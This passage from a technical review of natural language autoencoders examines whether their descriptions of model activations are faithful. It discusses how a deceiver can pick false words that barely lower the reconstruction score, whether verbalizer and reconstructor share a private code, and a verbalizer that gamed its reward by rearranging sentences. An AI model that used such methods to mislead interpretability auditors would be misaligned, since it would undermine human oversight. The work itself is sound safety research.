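Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar checks on NLAs for Claude models and found that shuffling the order of the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but it can't show that the content is true, since a false claim about the Korean royal annals, for example, would still be false in French.

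Someone who wants to deceive an auditor can reduce the signal further by choosing false words that barely lower the score. On a version of Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions with words that did not occur in the text. A random replacement lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173, but the replacement chosen to keep the score highest lowered it by only 0.022. Dingeto concludes that auditors must not use the score as a sign of truth when someone may be manipulating it.

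### Claims that recur at neighboring tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest another warning, which doesn't use the reconstructor. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim made at the final token. Repeated claims were more likely to be true. The reasoning is similar to that for agreement between samples, except that each description comes from a different activation. A theme that the target model tracks should appear at many positions, while an accidental invention is unlikely to recur.

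In one investigation, a repeated theme in the NLA's descriptions pointed to a fact that the researchers later confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian. The descriptions had mentioned Russian repeatedly, well before the reply began and before the prompt's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

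When used as a general warning, recurrence has the same weakness as the theme rule, because broad themes both recur more often than details and are true more often. An experimenter should therefore compare recurring and isolated claims that are equally specific. Some false claims will also recur, such as the habitual "book" and "song" of the secret-word tests, and these would look reliable by this measure. Recurrence also misses anything the target model represents at only one token, and it requires ten descriptions instead of one. No one appears to have published an AUROC for it, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have the graded claims needed to compute one.

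### How false descriptions can reconstruct well

Denamganaï discusses an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that tested how much it matters whether an NLA's early training examples are true. The experimenters trained two NLAs in the same way, except that one's warm start used ordinary summaries and the other's used deliberately implausible ones. After reinforcement learning, the two reconstructed activations almost equally well, with an FVE of 0.70 for the ordinary NLA and 0.68 for the other. A judge rated 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims as plausible, compared with 0.7% of the other's.

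Few of the standard NLA's claims were plausible either. Reinforcement learning lowered its share of plausible claims from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%, while the other NLA's share rose from 0.08% to 0.7%. Denamganaï notes that nobody has checked how valid the judge's plausibility ratings are. Still, a tenfold difference in plausibility with almost no difference in FVE is strong evidence that FVE is a poor way to choose between NLAs.

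Denamganaï's swapped-vocabulary proof shows why the training objective permits this. For example, suppose a target model has only two activations, $(1, 0)$ for text about the sea and $(0, 1)$ for text about the desert. One NLA describes them correctly. A second NLA has a verbalizer that swaps the words "sea" and "desert" and a reconstructor that swaps them back.

| Activation | First NLA writes | Second NLA writes | Both reconstruct | Squared error |
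|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, $(1, 0)$ | "sea" | "desert" | $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 0.4 |
| Desert, $(0, 1)$ | "desert" | "sea" | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.4 |

The first NLA is always right and the second is always wrong, but their reconstructions are identical. The same holds for any vocabulary. If $V$ is the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any one-to-one replacement of texts by other texts, then

$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h)).$$

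The argument implies that reconstruction error can fail as a warning of wrong descriptions. Suppose the first verbalizer sometimes writes the wrong word, and reconstruction error predicts these mistakes with an AUROC of 0.9. The swap makes every correct description wrong and every wrong one correct but leaves each reconstruction error unchanged, so the AUROC falls to 0.1. An auditor could not tell from the reconstruction errors alone which of the two NLAs produced them.

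A complete vocabulary swap is very unlikely in practice, because the warm start teaches ordinary English. The NLA with the implausible warm start doesn't simply swap the standard NLA's words either.

### Choosing a true account from a line-up

Denamganaï measured how well a reader can use NLA descriptions to reject false statements. A language model read a conversation and wrote a short, true account of one aspect of it, such as what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight altered versions of the account, each with one or two claims changed to something not in the conversation. For example, a story about "reality-shifting" might become one about "time-traveling". Another pass removed altered versions that were clumsy or arguably true. The reader saw the true account and the remaining altered versions in random order, along with some evidence about the conversation.

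The reader's score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account. A careful reader might do better than 50% without any evidence, for instance if the edits sound slightly unnatural. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation, which gives a floor, and reported

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

A language model reading the NLA descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.615, against a floor of 0.563. That gain of 0.052 is about 12% of the 0.437 between the floor and a perfect score of 1.

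The next table gives the gains for 96 conversations with Qwen. For the last column, Denamganaï reworded the true account but not the alternatives, so a reader couldn't succeed by matching the original phrasing. An asterisk marks gains that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Reader and its evidence | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, conversation | 99.7% | 91.8% |
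| Language model, NLA description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Small text-comparison model, conversation | 62.9% | not tested |
| Small text-comparison model, NLA description | 7.4%* | 2.6%* |
| NLA's reconstructor, NLA description | 17.8% | 2.0%* |
| NLA's reconstructor, activation | 17.7% | 2.4%* |

With Gemma-3-12B, a language model that read the descriptions gained about 25%. The near-perfect results for the conversation are partly due to the filter, which had already removed rivals that a judge with the conversation could not reject. But the small text-comparison model also did far better with the conversation than any reader did with the description.

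Telling conversations apart was much easier. A language model given only the NLA description ranked the right account above 86% of true accounts of other conversations. Denamganaï's explanation is that NLA training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct its activation, and never for ruling out a false alternative.

Lek and colleagues found more usable detail in a similar test. They paired texts with similar wording and wrote a question for each pair that had a different answer for each text. Without a description, the judge gave the right answer a probability of 50%. Late in training, the right text's description raised this to a typical value between 68% and 82%. The two results are compatible because two separate texts usually differ in more ways than an account and a copy with one claim changed.

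The last row of the table is the most direct test of whether reconstruction is a sign of truth. The NLA's reconstructor turns each account into a vector, and the reader picks the account whose vector is closest in direction to the real activation. The true account beat 53.7% of its rivals, which is not clearly better than chance. With activations from other conversations it beat 43.8%, so the right activation helped a little. After rewording, however, the two figures were 41.4% and 40.0%. The reconstructor had mostly responded to phrasing, so a warning based on it could penalize a true claim for unusual wording.

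The reconstructor had trained on long descriptions rather than one-sentence accounts, which may have hurt its performance. The rival accounts also came from a separate model, so Denamganaï did not test whether a reader can catch an NLA's own false claims. Those might be easier to catch if they clash with the rest of the description, or harder if the reconstructor has learned to rely on them.

A private code between verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't explain the poor results. A reconstructor from the Gemma NLA, which had never trained with the Qwen verbalizer, worked about as well on the Qwen descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor. The Gemma pair showed some sign of a private code, since its own reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than an outside one on the original wording. This advantage disappeared after rewording.

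Other ways of reading the activation did not help much. Denamganaï prompted an activation oracle for Gemma with "Describe this text." and gave the language model the oracle's output instead of the NLA description, which produced a gain of 19%. This result may understate what oracles can do, since they are trained to answer specific questions.

### Whether a hint caused the answer

An auditor could resolve every line-up by reading the conversation. Denamganaï's second experiment tests whether a hint caused the target model's answer, which can be determined only from the model's processing. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, first without a hint and then with one. One hint gave a professor's opinion, for example, and another contained what looked like the hidden code of an automatic grader.

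Suppose the model answers B without a hint and D when a professor recommends D. The hint caused the answer. In a matching control, the professor recommends B and the model still answers B, so the hint changed nothing. Both conversations contain a recommendation followed by the recommended answer, and only the run without a hint distinguishes them. The reader isn't given that run, so it has to infer whether the hint caused the answer or the model would have given it anyway.

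A reader who knows the subject could score well without any information about the model, because the hint always points to a wrong answer in the first kind of case and usually points to a right one in the controls. Guessing that the wrong hints were the influential ones gives an AUROC of 0.82 on one set of questions. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on cases where every hint was wrong.

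On those cases, no reader of the NLA descriptions or the activations gained more than 8% for either model. A language model that read the conversation gained about 17% for Qwen but only 4% for Gemma, probably by estimating how tempting each hint was. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question and its subject, and indicated that an answer was due.

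However, the activations did contain the information. Linear probes trained to recognize the influential hints reached AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.73 on the two question sets for Qwen, and 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma. When Denamganaï used only questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint, so that knowing the answers was no help, the probe still reached 0.84 on one set.

Bazzani and Mossing suggested, based on an earlier hint test, that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. In Denamganaï's test, at least, the activations did contain this information, but the decoder failed to read it out. The two tests used different models, and Bazzani and Mossing read the activation at the misleading mark, while Denamganaï read it just before the answer, where a probe worked best.

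A warning about false claims would not catch this omission, just as it would not catch the NLAs that never mentioned reward models. Denamganaï tested only one position, so NLA descriptions of other positions may mention the hint.

### Flow-NLA

If the standard reward is part of the problem, changing it might reduce confabulation at the source. Lek and colleagues start from a limitation of rewarding a single best guess. For activations of length one, the lowest average squared error that any reconstructor can reach with a description $z$ is

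$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that the description could refer to. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, just like the average of all four directions. The best possible error is 2 with or without the description, so this accurate information earns no reward.

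Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and asks it to work out the noise. If the noisy vector lies between north and east, the description "east or west" now helps, because it excludes north. The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

$$R(h, z) = -\frac12\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\|^2\, d\lambda$$

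Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, $x_\lambda$ is the noisy activation, and $\lambda$ is the log signal-to-noise ratio. In the four-direction example, the accurate description scores about $\log 2$ higher than an uninformative one because it halves the number of possibilities.

The next table compares Flow-NLA with the standard recipe, which the same team trained on the same target models. The last two columns show scores from 0 to 100 for how well a judge can predict from the description whether the target model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

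| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Predicting behavior, standard | Predicting behavior, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 73.6 | 69.6 |

The descriptions also have fewer writing defects, and most of the losses in usefulness are small. But most claims are still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the rise in confabulation during training, and does much less to reduce the high rate already present after the warm start. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward still favors any wording that helps predict the activation, whether or not the text supports it.

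The new reward could also serve as a warning, but comparing it across activations would be misleading. It is part of a lower bound on how probable the activation is given the description:

$$\log p(h \mid z) \ge R(h, z) - c(h)$$

The term $c(h)$ doesn't depend on the description, so it cancels when the training procedure compares several descriptions of one activation. It remains when comparing two different activations, so a lower reward for one may only mean that it is harder to predict. An experimenter could subtract the reward for an activation without a description from the reward with one, then test whether the difference predicts false claims.

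### Rewarding claims that match the text

A more direct remedy is the short final training phase in which Bazzani and Mossing had a judge check the claims. It lasted 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four continuations of it and a group of descriptions, and scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy. A score $s$ added

$$0.0213 \times \frac{s - 5}{4}$$

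to the reconstruction reward, enough to make accuracy responsible for about half of the variation in the total. The judge's instructions gave high marks for specific, correct claims and almost none for statements too vague to be wrong.

The gain in accuracy weakened the reports of injected concepts. It also came with slightly vaguer descriptions, whose score rose from 3.2 to 3.6 on the researchers' vagueness scale.

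Applying a penalty for false claims throughout training had a much larger downside. One test document announces an event of a Korean language program and mentions Cornell gift cards. The standard NLA attributed the event to a student organization at UC Berkeley and then to a Korean club at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA penalized throughout training called it an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", probably at a university. This description avoids the invented universities but doesn't supply the correct one, so an auditor gets fewer false leads but also fewer specific ones.

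Dingeto tried and failed to train a verbalizer to make claims that the reconstruction depends on. The training reward rose, but the independent audit found that the share of grounded claims barely changed, from 2.1% before training to 2.5% with one method and 2.0% with the other. The verbalizers had mostly learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging sentences.

Bazzani and Mossing's reward is more successful because it compares the claims with something outside the NLA. This comparison also limits what the reward covers, since the judge is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state. An NLA could become accurate about the text and still produce unfounded claims about the target model's motives. A warning tuned on the remaining errors about the text might then miss those claims.

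Checking claims against the text can also encourage copying, because a quotation from the text is always correct. Copying arose even without the accuracy reward in an NLA that Bazzani and Mossing trained to read twelve consecutive activations at once. The longest passage that its descriptions shared with the source text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. When they gave a reconstructor only the last twelve tokens of the text instead of a description, it reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full NLA reached 0.8. A description that only repeated those tokens would therefore pass a factual check and reconstruct the activation fairly well, but an auditor would learn nothing from it that wasn't already in the text.
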